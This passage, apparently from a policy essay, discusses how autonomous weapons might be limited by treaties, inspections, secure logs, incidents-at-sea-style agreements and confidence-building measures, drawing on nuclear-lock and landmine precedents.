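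Someone would also have to read the code at least once, and no army wants an enemy to do that. An inspector who studied how a drone recognises tanks could look for a pattern of paint that makes it miss them, which would be the cheapest way to defeat the weapon. Even full access might not be enough, because engineers can't tell how a neural network will behave by reading its code. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting such networks are not yet good enough to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

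These difficulties apply mostly to peacetime inspection of weapons in storage. Battlefield evidence is easier to get because nobody has to give permission. Ukrainian investigators, for example, learned a lot from the missing antennas and readable software of the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia. A treaty limiting how states *use* autonomous weapons could draw on such wreckage. But the evidence arrives only after an attack, and a government that expected an investigation could fit a dummy antenna and encrypt the code.

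### Limits that might survive without inspectors

Some proposals try to avoid the problem by seeking narrower limits. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the risk of biased software and the loss of human dignity. Under such a ban, navies could keep their missile defences and air forces could keep their radar-hunting drones, so the major powers would give up less than under a general ban. American policy already makes a similar distinction, since the Pentagon has never extended its exemption for supervised defensive weapons to those that select humans as targets.

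A ban on targeting people would be no easier to verify, because whether a weapon recognises tanks or soldiers also depends on its software. It would also require the armies with the greatest demand for self-guiding weapons to give up one of the weapons' chief uses, since soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine.

Rules about hardware are easier to check. For example, a treaty could require every armed drone to carry a receiver for a stop command, and an inspector could confirm in minutes that the receiver was there and worked. But a drone with a working receiver can still choose its own targets.

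**Secure logs** could help to settle accusations of unlawful attacks. Suppose each drone records when an operator last sent it a command, what its camera showed and why it fired. The army keeps the log secret but sends its digital fingerprint to a neutral body the same day. If a rival later alleges an unlawful attack, the army can release that flight's log without revealing all its software, and the neutral body can confirm that nobody has edited the log since the army sent the fingerprint.

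A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log unless it transmits it first, which it can't do under jamming. Logs would therefore work better for drones that return than for those that operate furthest beyond human control. Logs also can't prove that the drone recorded events accurately, and the army might refuse to release an embarrassing one.

**Rules for incidents** need the least inspection because each side can watch the other's behaviour on radar. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and aircraft. Each navy promised to avoid collisions, to signal its intentions, and not to aim its guns or missile launchers at the other's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement restricted no weapons, and the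 two countries signed it despite the ongoing Vietnam War.

A similar agreement for uncrewed vehicles could set minimum distances and say which manoeuvres do not count as hostile. If two navies told each other that their drones swerve whenever anything comes within 500 metres, neither would need to program its own drones to treat a swerve as an attack. That would remove one way two sensible sets of rules might combine to start a fight. But a rival that knows the distance can use it to herd the drones wherever it likes. Navies may accept that risk in peacetime, though nobody would expect the rules to last in a war.

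### What the Americans shared about nuclear locks

Rivals could also share ways of making the weapons safer without limiting them. The usual precedent is the coded locks that President Kennedy ordered in June 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. The speech was public because American officials wanted the Soviet Union to hear about the idea and consider copying it. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans just as an authorised one would. The officials shared the concept and the reasons for it, but withheld the circuit designs, the handling of the codes and how engineers buried the lock inside the warhead so that a thief couldn't bypass it. The Soviet Union later built its own locks, though it had reasons to want them regardless of the speech.

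The United States treated other countries differently. From the 1970s, American scientists listened to French colleagues describe their warhead designs and told them whether they were on the right track, which people compared to a game of twenty questions. After the Soviet collapse, the United States gave Russia armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads. Exchanges with Chinese laboratories on guarding nuclear material ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of spying. After 2001, according to press reports, the United States gave Pakistan roughly $100 million worth of equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but not the locks. American officials worried about the law and about design secrets, and Pakistani officials worried that the locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

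The United States was therefore willing to share an idea with an enemy, but it gave equipment only to countries it no longer regarded as enemies. On that precedent, it might tell China how it decides that a drone has had enough testing, but it would not hand over its test software, and China would be unwise to install any it was given.

Nuclear locks differ from safety methods for autonomous weapons in several ways. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful or accurate, so the Americans lost nothing militarily if Soviet bombs had locks too. But a method that finds errors in target recognition helps a drone hit more of the right targets, so sharing it would make a rival's drones both safer for bystanders and better at destroying one's own tanks. Even if sharing it only made the drones safer, the rival might use that as a reason to fly more of them.

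A lock can also be explained in a sentence, and any country that can build a nuclear bomb can build one. But good testing of autonomous weapons depends on large datasets and knowledge of the particular software. A general principle such as "test against people who are trying to fool it" is easy to share, but every serious arms maker already knows it. The useful information is the list of tricks that worked, which an army has the most reason to hide.

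Finally, leaders have a selfish reason to want locks, which protect them against disloyal officers. Moscow therefore had a motive to install them without any promise from Washington. Some safeguards on drones also benefit the side that installs them, since no general wants drones that attack their own side. But a safeguard that protects only the enemy's civilians appeals mainly to governments that already care about those civilians.

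The closest drone equivalent to the locks on nuclear weapons is probably a simple device, separate from the recognition software, that disarms the warhead after a set time or outside a set area. Engineers could describe the device to a rival without revealing how the drone finds its targets, and the device would not improve the drone's aim. They would have to keep the exact times and boundaries secret, or an enemy could wait until the warheads were disarmed.

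### Horowitz and Scharre's proposals

In January 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published *AI and International Stability*, which collected ideas for confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

Several of their proposals concern testing. Governments could publicly commit not to field military AI without rigorous testing, explain in general terms how they test it, and develop shared technical standards through civilian bodies. None of this requires revealing code. These steps are useful if they give testers inside each government something to cite when a superior wants to cut corners, but a government can easily publish a good testing process and then ignore it.

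Horowitz and Scharre suggested another kind of agreement, covering incidents between autonomous vehicles and modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also discussed marking vehicles to show that they are operating autonomously, keeping them out of certain areas, and promising that only people will decide to launch nuclear weapons. Markings are the least convincing of these. A ship's captain might be more careful around a drone with a light showing that it is operating autonomously, but a navy could use the light to bluff, or conceal a drone's autonomy by leaving it off.

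Progress since 2021 has been uneven. The American declaration of 2023 adopted much of the language on testing, and the expert group's report of September 2026 includes measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two presidents made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. No major rivals have announced an incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles, although that proposal would do the most to limit accidental clashes and would require rivals to share the fewest secrets.

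One reason may be that governments treat military contacts as a favour they can withdraw. China cut off several channels with the American armed forces in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and most did not reopen until the end of 2023. The channels were therefore closed when tension was high, which is when navies most need them to explain a stray drone. Under the 1972 agreement, by contrast, the American and Soviet navies kept up their yearly meetings through most of the crises of the 1980s, perhaps because officers ran them and politicians mostly left them alone.

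Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology, but that governments can adopt confidence-building measures sooner. That seems right, though such measures shouldn't be expected to limit numbers, since two countries could follow all of Horowitz and Scharre's suggestions and still build drones as fast as their factories allowed.

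### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one among themselves. Some campaigners quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) called for this before the conference ended. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem must now go elsewhere.

Moving negotiations out of a forum that requires consensus has worked before, at least as a way of getting a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty by denying it consensus. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. In 1997, after the convention that now deals with autonomous weapons had failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside it in about a year. More than 160 countries eventually joined the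 ban.

The mine treaty is the best evidence that such an agreement can influence countries that reject it. Legal exports of these mines almost stopped. The United States never joined, but for years it limited its use of them largely to the Korean peninsula. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly make banks, parts suppliers and software companies reluctant to help build the kinds it bans. It would also set a written standard that a court or a later government could use, whereas a text that Russia can veto may never set one.

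NSCAI feared that a ban on autonomous weapons would bind mainly the countries that obey international law, and there is precedent for this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. A ban on autonomous weapons would be about as hard to verify, and Russia would not sign it. Germany might then have to give up weapons that Russia, its most likely enemy, was using, and German officers would have to work out what they could lawfully do beside American units that had them. The treaty on cluster munitions dealt with the problem of working with allies by letting members fight alongside non-members, and a ban on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause.

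The two arguments partly concern different countries. Ireland or New Zealand would give up little by accepting a ban, and it might slow the spread of crude weapons to civil wars and armed groups. But a ban could put a country facing the Russian army at an enormous disadvantage. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the mine treaty after keeping to it for about 12 to 21 years, because they judged that staying in had become too dangerous.
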